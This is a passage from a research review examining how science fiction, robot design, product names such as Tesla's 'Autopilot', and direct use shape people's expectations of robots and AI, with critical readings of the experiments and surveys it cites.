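What visitors had read accounted for about 19% of the variation in usefulness ratings and 11% of the variation in willingness. If the groups were about the same size, the story and leaflet groups differed by a *d* of about 0.67 for usefulness and 0.79 for willingness, which are fairly large effects. The leaflet did not make people more willing to have a Telenoid than reading nothing, so information alone was not enough. The story left its readers neutral about having the robot at home, with an average just under 4, the midpoint of the scale, while the other visitors were mildly against it.

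In Mara and Appel's later paper, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), readers of the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did. They also found it more human-like, and in the statistical analysis this accounted for the difference in eeriness. According to OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015), they found it more appealing as well. Both papers report the same experiment with the same museum visitors, so the second does not confirm the first.

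EEJournal's title, *Giving a robot an origin story makes you more likely to trust it*, overstates the experiment's result. The researchers did not measure trust, and the visitors had nothing to lose by being wrong about the robot. Telenoid is also a poor stand-in for an autonomous system, because a person spoke through it.

EEJournal quotes some of the story, which introduces Telenoid as "a communication robot of the new interstellar time" that helps people on Earth maintain their relationships. No visitor read a story in which Telenoid spied on its owner or turned against her. The experiment shows that a story presenting a particular robot as helpful can improve people's first impression of that robot a few minutes later. A frightening story might worsen that impression just as much. Most well-known films about robots, however, are not about the robot the viewer is going to meet.

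### A film, and the same viewers two weeks later

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, used a full-length film instead of a page of text. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch either *Robot and Frank* or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (both 2012). In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends his service robot. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine and has nothing to do with robots. Viewers found the two films equally absorbing.

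Afterwards the students answered questions about service robots for elderly people. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who had watched *Robot and Frank* scored a full point higher on having a clear idea of what such robots could do, and two weeks later the difference was still 0.97 points. But they were hardly more willing to use or buy one, with a difference of 0.16 points on the day and 0.12 two weeks later, and either could easily be due to chance. The margin of error on the day was roughly −0.3 to +0.7 points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit or a small harm. With groups of 29 and 27, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if it was large, about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

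Appel and colleagues emphasised an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that the robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. The film was associated with a 0.30-point rise in willingness through this route. However, its total effect was only 0.16 points and its direct effect was 0.03, so the other routes in the model must have added up to about −0.17. The researchers suggest that understanding a new technology better may also put people off. They assigned only the film at random, so the links between clarity, principles and willingness are correlations between answers in the same questionnaire and could run in either direction.

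The finding about clarity is the firmest, but the students only rated how clear their idea was, and nobody checked whether it was correct. A viewer can come away from *Robot and Frank* with a vivid picture of a care robot that banters, keeps secrets and helps plan a burglary. If a real care robot can only fetch things and remind its owner to take pills, the clearer expectation makes disappointment more likely.

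### Newer experiments

*How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025) reports a University of Portsmouth experiment with 228 adults. Half of them watched a 30-second video of a humanlike robot shaking hands with a café customer, looked at pictures of friendly robots and read a short story about a robot waitress. Their negative attitudes to robots fell by 0.37 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The story may have contributed nothing, because the same people also saw the video and the pictures. The control group saw no material and answered the questions only once, so the fall may partly reflect participants answering differently the second time, or guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

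*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, AI and robots, describes a 2021 study by James Bingaman and colleagues. They showed a representative sample texts and pictures, some of them from films, that presented AI either as social progress or as a Pandora's box. The presentation affected whether people supported developing AI or banning it. Of the studies covered here, this is the closest to an experiment with dark material, but it used illustrated arguments instead of stories, and the text may have had more effect than the pictures.

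The other study shows why a comparison is necessary. A. P. Kumar and S. Rukmini (2024) questioned 128 engineering students after they watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. About 77% said that mechanisation would fundamentally change the world by 2030, and nearly half thought a takeover by machines was realistic. The researchers presented this as evidence that films shape anxieties about technology. As Pintér points out, they did not report what the students thought beforehand, and engineering students may well have expected great changes from machines anyway.

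Pintér concludes that few experiments have tested the effects of science fiction and that long-term studies are missing.

### Surveys that link fiction to fear

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,541 Americans in 2015 and published the results in 2017. About 26% reported a heightened fear of autonomous robots and AI. People who watched more science fiction films and television tended to be more afraid, even after the researchers controlled for demographics such as age, sex, education and income.

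The survey measured how often people watched science fiction but not which kind, so a devoted viewer of *Star Trek* and a devoted viewer of *The Terminator* could have the same score. A general tendency to worry could also explain some of the link between viewing and fear, because anxious people may watch more science fiction or be more affected by it. Those who feared robots and AI also tended to fear loneliness, unemployment and drones, and robot films are unlikely to be the main reason people fear loneliness.

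Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter (2018) studied opposition to autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. YouGov surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans for them in 2013. According to Pintér, they tested whether rewording the question or first reminding people of science fiction changed their opinions. Neither had a significant effect by itself. People who watched a lot of science fiction were much more likely to oppose the weapons, especially if they had just been reminded of it. Viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* opposed the weapons more than viewers of optimistic ones such as *Star Trek*.

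The interaction with the reminder fits the idea that fans have absorbed a lesson from fiction and apply it when something brings it to mind. But the researchers controlled only the reminder and the wording, not which films people had seen in the previous 30 years. Fans may differ from other people in their politics, interest in technology or how much they have read about weapons, and *Terminator* fans may differ from *Star Trek* fans in the same ways. People can also oppose autonomous weapons without distrusting machines, for example because they expect the weapons to work perfectly.

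Differences between generations are even weaker evidence. Laura Sartori and Giulia Bocca found in a 2023 survey that Italians born between 1997 and 2003 were considerably more afraid of AI than older people. Sartori and Bocca attributed this partly to dark series such as *Black Mirror*. But people of that age were also about to start careers that AI might change, which would be a reason for concern whether or not they watched such series.

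### Surveys that link fiction to acceptance

S. Shyam Sundar and colleagues (2016) studied 379 older adults and found the reverse of Liang and Lee's result. People who remembered more robots from films were less anxious about robots, and those who remembered human-like or sympathetic characters had more positive attitudes.

However, the number of film robots people remember is not a reliable measure of how many they have seen. If two people have seen the same films, the one who likes machines will probably remember more of the robots. Older people who can name many film robots may also have better memories in general, or have kept up with technology, and either could make a new device less daunting.

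Viewers can also look favourably on more distant technologies. Brewer and Cuddy surveyed 1,015 Americans for *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* and found that people who watched more science fiction were more supportive of mind uploading, the speculative idea of transferring a person's mind to a computer. This could be because people who are already excited by the idea seek out films about it.

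Watching science fiction may not make people more or less supportive of AI in general. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman, Paintsil and colleagues, 2022) reports a representative American survey in which viewing did not by itself predict support for AI. According to Pintér, viewers who followed technology news supported AI more, while viewers who regularly discussed technology with other people supported it less. If this pattern is real, a film's effect depends on what people read and hear about the same subject. But researchers who can compare several combinations of habits will sometimes find a pattern by chance.

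Research on how people choose stories can help in judging these surveys. In *Can fictional stories beat the congeniality bias?*, Appel, Gabel and colleagues ran two experiments asking more than 2,600 people how much they would like to read particular stories about refugees or religious faith. People preferred stories that agreed with their attitudes, whether the researchers described them as fiction or journalism, but only when the stories portrayed refugees or faith favourably. People with negative attitudes were not especially keen on negative stories.

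If people choose robot stories in the same way, those who like robots will seek out friendly ones, and this could explain much of the link between friendly fiction and acceptance. The result gives less reason to think that frightened people seek out *The Terminator*, so it leaves more of Liang and Lee's correlation unexplained. People may also choose robot stories for other reasons, such as the action.

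The surveys also conflict less than they seem to, because they measured attitudes to different things. A woman could watch science fiction every week, oppose autonomous weapons, worry about governments using AI and look forward to a robot that helps her out of the bath. Her answers would have supported a link between fiction and fear in Liang and Lee's survey, and between fiction and acceptance in Sundar and colleagues' survey.

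### Kitzinger's objection

The British researcher Jenny Kitzinger doubted that science fiction frightens the public in the way scientists often assume. In 2008 Kitzinger and Emma Hughes analysed 20 British focus groups and 45 follow-up interviews about genetically modified crops, stem cells and nanotechnology. According to Pintér, participants often mentioned science fiction, but frequently did so jokingly, ironically or critically. They used it to illustrate a point and seldom treated it as a source of facts.

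In a 2010 article, Kitzinger called science fiction an "alibi" because scientists who blame public fears on films can dismiss those fears without discussing them. For example, a hospital patient who says that a care robot reminds her of HAL may be asking whether a nurse can override it. That question is sensible wherever she got it from, and an engineer who replied that HAL is fictional would not be answering it.

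This is a good objection to how people use the claim about fear, but it is weaker as proof that fiction has no effect. A story can change what people think even when they know it is invented. The visitors in Austria presumably knew that Telenoid had not come from an interstellar age, but they still rated the robot differently. Appel, Gabel and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found no evidence that stories change beliefs less, on average, when people know the stories are fiction. People in a focus group may joke about a film partly because others are listening. Unlike some machines, crops and stem cells do not talk, so fiction may affect opinions of machines in ways these groups could not reveal.

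### Sixty students in Budapest

Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, explored this question by interviewing 60 university students in Budapest about AI and robots. The students were aged 19 to 23, and none studied science or engineering. Thirty were interviewed between October 2021 and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the other 30 between October 2024 and February 2025. Only 15 of the 60 said they liked science fiction.

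The interviewers asked students to imagine a very bad future and a very good one, however unlikely. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the students really expected.

Fifty students referred to science fiction without prompting. When asked about a bad future, one answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third of the students used films as shorthand in this way, assuming the interviewer would know the plot. Some had never seen the films they mentioned, including one who said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

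Few students took the films literally, which supports Kitzinger. Most thought that science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it. Six called it entirely unrealistic, and two called it highly realistic. The students generally thought the worst scenarios were 100 to 200 years away, if possible at all. A few had become more favourable to AI because the films seemed so one-sidedly negative.

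But the students found it harder to describe a good future than a bad one. Their bad futures were stories about uprisings, dictatorships and people in hiding, while their good ones were mostly lists of improvements, such as better healthcare or robots that do the washing-up. Vicsek and Pinter found only a few references to positive portrayals, including one film, *Her*, in which a man's relationship with a computer ends badly. They call the difference between the good and bad futures an "imagination gap". They argue that people can doubt that a film predicts the future and still rely on it to imagine what might happen.

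This goes beyond Kitzinger's objection and also casts doubt on relying too heavily on self-reports. Eight students said that science fiction had not influenced them, but seven of them mentioned it unprompted. Mentioning a film does not prove that it influenced a student's opinions, because the student may have thought of unemployment first and *WALL-E* second. The interviews are strong evidence that fiction supplies examples, but much weaker evidence that it changes attitudes.

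The imagination gap may have causes besides films. Trouble is easier to describe than contentment on almost any subject, and several students said that a happy world makes a dull story. Researchers could test whether robot films were responsible by asking the same students to imagine good and bad futures for something that rarely appears in films, such as dentistry. If the bad future were easier to describe by the same margin, science fiction would not be the explanation. The 60 students were also young, educated city-dwellers, so they do not represent Hungarians in general or people elsewhere.

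How often people mention fiction depends heavily on the question. In a study of Americans by Karim Nader and colleagues, 11% named a fictional AI when asked to describe AI in one word. When Sonia Brondi and colleagues asked 422 young Italians what the word "robot" brought to mind, about 15% mentioned films. The proportion was far higher in Budapest, at 50 out of 60, where students talked for up to an hour about machines 50 to 100 years in the future. Nobody has experience of such machines, so films were likely to come up.

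### From fiction to experience

Researchers often attribute fiction's influence to lack of contact, because people who have never encountered a robot must get their ideas about robots from other sources. This explanation was reasonable for AI in general when few people had knowingly used it, but more than a billion people now use chatbots. It still seems reasonable for humanoid robots, which very few people have used.

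The Budapest interviews suggest that using AI changed how students thought about it. In the first wave, many students had no direct experience of advanced AI. Some had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but did not consider it real AI. In the second wave, many had used ChatGPT or the image generator Midjourney, and they drew more on that experience and less on films. They talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Students in the first wave often assumed that AI could not be truly creative, but this assumption had largely disappeared by the second wave.

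Because the waves consisted of different people, the comparison can't show whether any individual changed their mind, and with 30 students in each, some of the difference may come from who happened to take part. News about AI also increased enormously between the waves, so the second group had not only used AI but also read and heard more about it. Press coverage had already shifted in the same direction. Pintér cites a study by Yujia Zhai and colleagues of almost 40 years of media coverage, which found that films dominated discussion of AI from the 1990s and then lost ground to real products that anyone could use.

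Experience with AI also affected students' views in different ways. Some said that using AI had shown them how much films exaggerate. Others thought that if ChatGPT could already talk so fluently, the films might be less far-fetched than they had supposed. A good conversation with a chatbot is compatible with both conclusions because it shows what the system can do now, but very little about what a later one might do.

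*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments about AI* describes an experiment from April 2023, when many people had barely used a chatbot. Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues had some of their 220 participants chat briefly with a chatbot, while the others did not. As the title indicates, the conversation affected people's more immediate feelings but not their feelings about AI in general. One short chat is a weak test of the effects of years of daily use. Still, people could plausibly learn a lot about the chatbot they are using and keep an opinion of AI as a whole that came from films or the news.

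Lack of contact therefore explains only part of fiction's appeal. It is still a good explanation for humanoid robots, because people who know them only from characters like C-3PO and the Terminator have little else to base their expectations on. Vicsek and Pinter asked about robots and AI together, so we can't tell from their results whether students now rely on experience for chatbots but still rely on films for robots. People may also begin to expect robots to talk as well as ChatGPT does, and those mistaken expectations would come from a real machine.

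For chatbots, the explanation applies only to questions that people can't answer by using them. A user can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes good letters, without relying on films. But years of daily use would not show whether it has feelings, or whether a far more capable successor would obey its makers. On those questions, people who use AI constantly have hardly more direct experience than the students of 2021 did, and films still provide the most familiar answers.

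## What besides fiction sets people's expectations?

A robot that turns to look at whoever is speaking seems to be listening, because people usually follow someone's gaze when they are paying attention. But a simple program can make a robot do this without any understanding. In *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots*, Malle, Fischer and colleagues call entertainment and the media obvious sources of exaggerated expectations, but focus on five others: misleading design, deception, social norms, automatic reactions to humanlike cues, and "expanded inferences". They draw on other people's research and do not measure how much each source contributes.

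### What a robot's body and manners suggest

Misleading design makes a robot appear to have abilities it lacks. Pepper, a humanoid robot from the Japanese company SoftBank, had arms that seemed to gesture and eyes that seemed to follow people, and its marketing mentioned an "emotional engine". According to Malle and colleagues, it had no internal model of emotion, only some pre-written sentences meant to be cute or funny. Researchers add to the problem when they have a hidden operator control a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. Unless someone explains this afterwards, the participants leave overestimating what robots can do.

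Misleading design becomes deception when the maker intends the false impression, for instance to sell the robot. Intent matters for deciding who is to blame, but the user may form the same expectation either way. That expectation can have practical consequences. In one study the chapter cites, people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food.

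Social norms differ from other influences because people can follow them without being mistaken about anything. Someone who says "fine, thanks" to a robot may know that it is a machine and simply find it rude not to answer, so politeness is poor evidence of what a person expects. But jobs also have norms, so if a hospital calls its robot a nursing assistant, patients may expect it to behave as a nursing assistant should.

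People react to machines automatically, before they have thought about what the machine is. They follow a humanlike robot's gaze and take its visual perspective. In one study, people took a figure's perspective even when the researchers told them it was made of wax. A robot's features also affect what people think it can do or feel. A torso, arms and fingers lead people to think that it can perceive, learn, act and communicate, while eyelashes, skin and clothes lead them to credit it with feelings and a sense of right and wrong. Dressing a delivery robot might therefore make it seem kinder but no better at deliveries.

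### When one skill implies another

In an expanded inference, people see something a robot can do and assume it has other abilities too. Malle and colleagues describe a robot that can entertain or even tutor a child but cannot recognise that the child is choking on a toy. Parents don't ask whether a human tutor would notice a choking child, because practically anyone who can teach arithmetic would. A good lesson from the robot is evidence that it can teach, but not that it can look after a child.

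The inference works for people because human abilities tend to occur together. Some depend on others, as long division depends on subtraction, and some are so common that nearly everyone has them. Malle and colleagues argue that people find it hard to imagine a being whose abilities do not build on each other.

Another of their examples is now dated. They describe a robot that says "Hi, how are you?" but cannot answer the same question, but a robot with a modern language model can answer it easily. The tutor example is less dated. A chatbot can explain in detail what to do when a child is choking, but a tutoring robot built on one will not help unless someone has also given it the means to notice and respond.

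### How people generalise from a chatbot's answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied the same kind of inference for systems that have no body. They asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked whether they wanted to change their estimate. If *b*(*x*) is a person's belief that the model will get question *x* right, and *b*(*x* | *x′*) is the belief after seeing its answer to question *x′*, the change is:

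Δ = *b*(*x* | *x′*) − *b*(*x*)

The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from arithmetic to law. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, Δ was zero. For example, people did not assume that a model that knew about a television sitcom could also add numbers. They did generalise between questions that seemed related, such as one about chemistry and one about metabolism. These generalisations were consistent enough that BERT, a small language model, could learn to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs.

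BERT's predictions also suggest that a model's wrong answers are more likely than its right ones to change what people believe about it. On average, BERT gave a 46% probability that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about whether the model could answer another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. For example, people learn little about a model's knowledge of chemistry when it gets a basic question about colours right, but a wrong answer makes them doubt that it knows chemistry, which would be sensible if the model were a student.

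The questions that are hard for language models are not always the ones that are hard for students. Llama-2, a model from 2023, correctly worked out a football player's position after a series of swaps, then failed an almost identical puzzle. It also answered a question about David Hume's moral philosophy correctly but failed one about whether it was clearly wrong to stab a man or to take away a son's games. In each case, people who had seen the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

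Vafa and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how this could make a more capable model less useful. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. Users work out the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, but they assume the second can do all mathematics. Suppose they ask 100 questions of each kind that they think a model can answer.

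| | Arithmetic | Single-variable calculus | Multivariable calculus | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic-only model | 100 right | not asked | not asked | 100% |
| More capable model | 100 right | 100 wrong | 100 right | 67% |

The more capable model produced twice as many right answers, along with 100 wrong ones. On these numbers, its users are worse off only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

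Vafa and colleagues then compared how well eight real models matched people's expectations. GPT-4 came first when mistakes mattered no more than missed opportunities, but last when users would need to be 99% sure of an answer before relying on it. The researchers conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. In the 99% condition, all eight scores were between 0.379 and 0.392. The score depended almost entirely on the questions a model had got wrong, so GPT-4 gained hardly anything from making fewer mistakes. Scores in this range imply that people would have given every model a little over a 60% chance of getting those questions right. The beliefs in this comparison were also BERT's predictions, based on one answer at a time, rather than the opinions of people who had used GPT-4. A safer conclusion is that GPT-4's mistakes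 were about as hard to foresee as those of much weaker models.

### Long and confident answers

People also judge an answer by how it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 Americans read questions with a language model's answers and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Some saw the models' normal explanations. Others saw versions in three lengths that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons, while the longest typically had between 64 and 115 words.

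The wording strongly affected people's confidence, as it should if it is informative. Longer explanations also raised confidence, but did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by the probability that a person is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest answers, which contained no explanation.

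People scored about 0.59 to 0.60 with the models' normal explanations, while the probabilities that the models assigned internally to their own answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but their explanations mostly did not convey it.

A long explanation is better evidence of knowledge when it comes from a person than from a language model. People who do not know a subject usually run out of things to say, but a language model can write a fluent paragraph in support of any answer. Readers who are impressed by such a paragraph may be making the same inference as the parents who watch the robot teach.

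Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about half right, and people could reasonably have expected better. The choice of questions does not explain the effect of explanation length, because the same questions appeared with explanations of different lengths.

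People's estimates improved when the researchers counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Their own answers did not improve, probably because few knew enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

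The models in this study, GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, are now old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which should reduce overconfidence on questions like these, but greater accuracy doesn't make the length of an explanation a better guide to whether it is true.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The best models of 2026 still fail some tasks that people find easy. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question.

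Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. But people rarely apply this arithmetic to each other's basic skills. An adult who has counted the mugs in one picture can count them in the next, so one success seems enough to show that a person can count.

The exam also shows why success on hard tasks is a poor guide to performance on easy ones. Leading models have reached gold-medal standard in an international programming contest, and a person who could do that could certainly count mugs. In models the two abilities are largely separate, so a user who has seen only a model's mathematics knows very little about how well it interprets images. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more time to reason helped far less with images than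 with text.

Kelly and colleagues included a question in their exam only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd in a system that seemed so capable. The questions were therefore selected for being likely to contradict people's expectations, so the scores cannot show how often those expectations are wrong in ordinary use.

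Even on these questions, the best models were right on almost every try. Someone who assumes that a model good at programming can also count mugs will usually be correct, far more often than with the models Vafa and colleagues tested. The remaining errors matter most in work where one wrong answer spoils the result. Because these errors are rare, users have few chances to learn where they occur.

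### What does "Autopilot" promise?

A product's name can create expectations before anyone has seen the product work. In a survey published in 2020, Eric Teoh of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research organisation funded by insurers, gave about 2,000 drivers the names of driver-assistance systems without the makers' names and asked what would be safe to do while using them. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the four other names. One of the four was Super Cruise, the only system in the survey designed for hands-free driving.

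Many of the drivers must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so their answers may reflect the company's reputation and years of news coverage as well as the word itself. Malle and colleagues also think labels matter, and contrast Autopilot with more modest names such as "Traffic Jam Assist". They point out that people are used to being either a driver or a passenger in a car, and that passengers read, chat and nap. A name that suggests the car is driving may encourage people to act like passengers even though the system still needs a driver.

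California's Department of Motor Vehicles brought a case against Tesla over its marketing. From May 2021, Tesla had used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and had described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The cars could not drive themselves. An administrative law judge found the terms misleading. In a passage that the Daily Dot quotes, the judge wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably expect a car sold with "Full Self-Driving Capability" to drive safely without "constant, undivided attention" from a person.

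The department adopted the judge's findings in December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars, but the department gave the company 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and kept both licences, according to California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

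Tesla has also sued to overturn the decision. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, the company argues that the department produced no evidence that any real consumer was confused, and that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing repeated warnings that the driver must pay attention.

The first argument has some force as a point about evidence, since deciding what a reasonable consumer would believe means judging what a typical person would think, not counting what actual people think. Teoh surveyed actual people but gave them only the names, so the survey cannot show what owners believe after reading the warnings. The second argument depends on warnings correcting the impression a name has given. George McGee, the driver in the Florida crash, would have seen such warnings if Tesla is right that they are unavoidable, yet he testified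 that he expected the car to brake for an obstacle. One driver's testimony cannot show how common that belief is.

A separate private lawsuit shows how hard it can be to trace buyers' beliefs to a particular claim. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court threw out an order allowing Tesla customers in California to sue as a group. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*, the court did so because there was no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. Buyers may also have heard about the cars from friends, salespeople or the news, and few could say afterwards where each belief came from.

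### The same machine, introduced differently

Experiments can avoid this difficulty by keeping the machine the same and changing only how it is presented. In a 2014 study, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley did this with a driving simulator. Some of their 100 participants used a simulated car that controlled its own steering and speed. Others used a comparable car that was also named Iris and given a gender and a human voice. People trusted Iris to perform more competently, although the additions had nothing to do with driving.

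Iris had a voice as well as a name, so the experiment does not show the effect of a humanlike description alone. Kate Darling, Palash Nandy and Cynthia Breazeal came closer to isolating this effect in 2015, when they asked people to hit a small toy robot with a mallet. People hesitated longer if the researchers had introduced the robot with a name and a personal history. But hesitation is a sign of sympathy, and people can feel sorry for a robot without expecting it to be intelligent.

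The museum experiment with the android Telenoid also changed only the introduction, but the humanlike description was a science fiction story. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of describing a machine in human terms from the effect of fiction.

### Can researchers separate these sources from fiction?

The same problem affects much of the research on humanlike cues. Iris may have seemed competent because people associate a human voice with a human mind, or because a talking car reminded them of KITT. Waytz and his colleagues showed that the humanlike features had an effect, but memories of television could explain it. Similarly, people may attribute feelings to a robot with an expressive face because human faces express feelings, or because robots with such faces in films usually turn out to have feelings.

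People took the visual perspective of a humanlike figure even when they believed it was made of wax, which is harder to attribute to films about robots. This suggests that a human shape is enough for some basic reactions, though taking a figure's perspective is very different from expecting it to hold a conversation.

The studies of language models offer another way to separate the two. Films may well influence *b*(*x*), the belief that people start with, since computers in films tend to be good at almost everything. The change, Δ, comes after people have seen a particular answer. When they generalise from chemistry to metabolism, they follow the way these subjects go together in human education, and it is hard to think of a film that would have taught them this. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, each participant read answers of different lengths, so the effect of length cannot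 be due to some people having seen more films than others.

Product names also set expectations, though fiction can influence how people understand them. People can misunderstand "Full Self-Driving" from the ordinary meaning of the words, without drawing on science fiction. "Autopilot" comes from aviation, where pilots continue to supervise the system, but many drivers have presumably seen cockpits only on screen, so their idea of autopilot may come partly from fiction.

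Researchers could test the role of films more directly by showing people two robots that are rated equally humanlike, only one of which resembles a well-known film character. Some participants would know the film and others would not. If the resemblance raised expectations only among those who knew the film, memory of the character would be the likely cause. If both groups expected the same of both robots, the humanlike body would probably be enough to explain their expectations. Neither result would rule out an earlier influence of films on the design, because designers watch films too and may have given the robot a face because of them.

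## What happens when a machine falls short of expectations or exceeds them?

A machine that does less than people expected should disappoint them, and one that does more should please them. Komatsu and Yamada, in *Adaptation gap hypothesis*, turned this idea into a set of predictions. They use the name "adaptation gap" for the expectation gap and define it as:

AG = F(after) − F(before)

F(before) is how well a person expects a robot or other artificial agent to function, and F(after) is how well they think it functioned once they have used it. Komatsu and Yamada predicted that most people would be disappointed and stop using the agent if F(after) was lower than F(before), a negative gap, and that most would keep using it if the gap was positive. They expected people with no gap to regard the agent as just an instrument.

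### A robot that was right 60% of the time

Twenty Japanese students played a video game in which a character walks past 100 sets of three hills. One hill in each set hides a gold coin. A robot beside the player suggested where to look, and the player could follow or ignore the suggestion. Each coin earned one point in the first 80 sets and ten points after that, and students could exchange their points for stationery.

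Half of the students had AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which barked once, twice or three times to indicate a hill. The others had a Lego Mindstorms robot, which beeped. A hidden operator controlled both robots so that 60% of their suggestions were right. Before and after the game, students rated the robot's function and how much they liked it. Komatsu and Yamada then divided the students by whether their rating of its function had fallen or risen.

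| | Negative gap (10 students) | Positive gap (9 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected function | 68.7% | 42.6% |
| Perceived function | 51.0% | 63.4% |
| Average gap | −17.7 | +20.8 |
| Change in liking (maximum score 63) | −3.4 | +4.9 |
| Game score | 138.8 | 145.9 |

Liking fell in the first group and rose in the second, as predicted, but game scores did not differ significantly. Komatsu and Yamada excluded the only student with a gap of exactly zero, so they did not test the third prediction. The type of robot did not significantly affect anything they measured, including what students expected of it.

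The game scores suggest that students used the robot too little. The program hid the coins at random, so players had no better guide than the robot. Following all its suggestions would have earned about 168 points on average, and pure guessing about 93. The students averaged about 142, so they must have overruled the robot fairly often.

### Why sorting people by their own gap is a problem

Komatsu and Yamada sorted students by how their ratings had changed rather than assigning each student a gap, which leaves their results open to regression to the mean. Ratings vary with mood, attention and guesswork, so someone who gives an unusually high first rating will probably give a lower one next time, even if nothing has changed. Sorting by the direction of change puts many of the unusually high first ratings in one group and many of the unusually low ones in the other.

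The gaps in the table are about as large as this process would produce. Across all 20 students, the average gap was close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. If changes follow a bell curve centred on zero, the average rise and the average fall will each be about 0.8 standard deviations. That is about 18 points, close to the 20.8 and 17.7 in the experiment.

The way students were sorted into groups could also explain why those who expected most ended up with the lower opinion of equally accurate robots. A low second rating was part of what put students in that group, so the difference may not mean that high expectations made the robot seem worse.

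Liking was scored separately and changed in the same direction as the gap, so regression to the mean does not fully explain the result. The link remained after Komatsu and Yamada adjusted for how much students had liked the robot at the start. But the liking questionnaire asked about confidence in the robot and whether students could leave important tasks to it, which overlaps with judging its function. A student who grew fond of AIBO may also have rated its function more generously, in which case liking affected the gap.

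The gap (AG) is also hard to interpret because it combines two ratings. Suppose two students both decide that a robot functions at 60%, after one had expected 80% and the other 40%. If the gap matters, the second student should like the robot more. But even if liking depended only on the final rating, F(after), it would still tend to correlate with AG, because F(after) is part of AG. To separate the effect of the gap from that of the final rating, researchers need to vary what people expect while keeping the machine's performance the same.

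In a later experiment with a colleague, Komatsu and Yamada counted how many of an agent's suggestions people accepted. People with positive gaps accepted significantly more suggestions than people with negative gaps. This extends the idea from liking an agent to relying on it, though comparing people with different gaps raises the same questions about cause.

Komatsu and Yamada's analysis also used only the sign of the gap, so a shortfall of one point counted the same as a shortfall of 40. *From Failing to Exceeding User Expectations* (Hu, Crisp and colleagues, 2026) is a large-scale study of how the size and direction of the gap relate to people's intention to adopt a robot. People may overlook a small shortfall, and a disappointment may put them off more than an equally large pleasant surprise attracts them.

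### A clever robot and a clumsy one

Horstmann and Krämer (2020), in *Expectations vs. actual behavior of a social robot*, randomly assigned 162 participants, nearly all students, an expectation and a level of robot performance. All of them read a description of Nao, a small humanoid robot, that praised its interaction skills. Half also read that Nao would help people with exhausting work, and the other half read that it would surpass people and take over many of their tasks.

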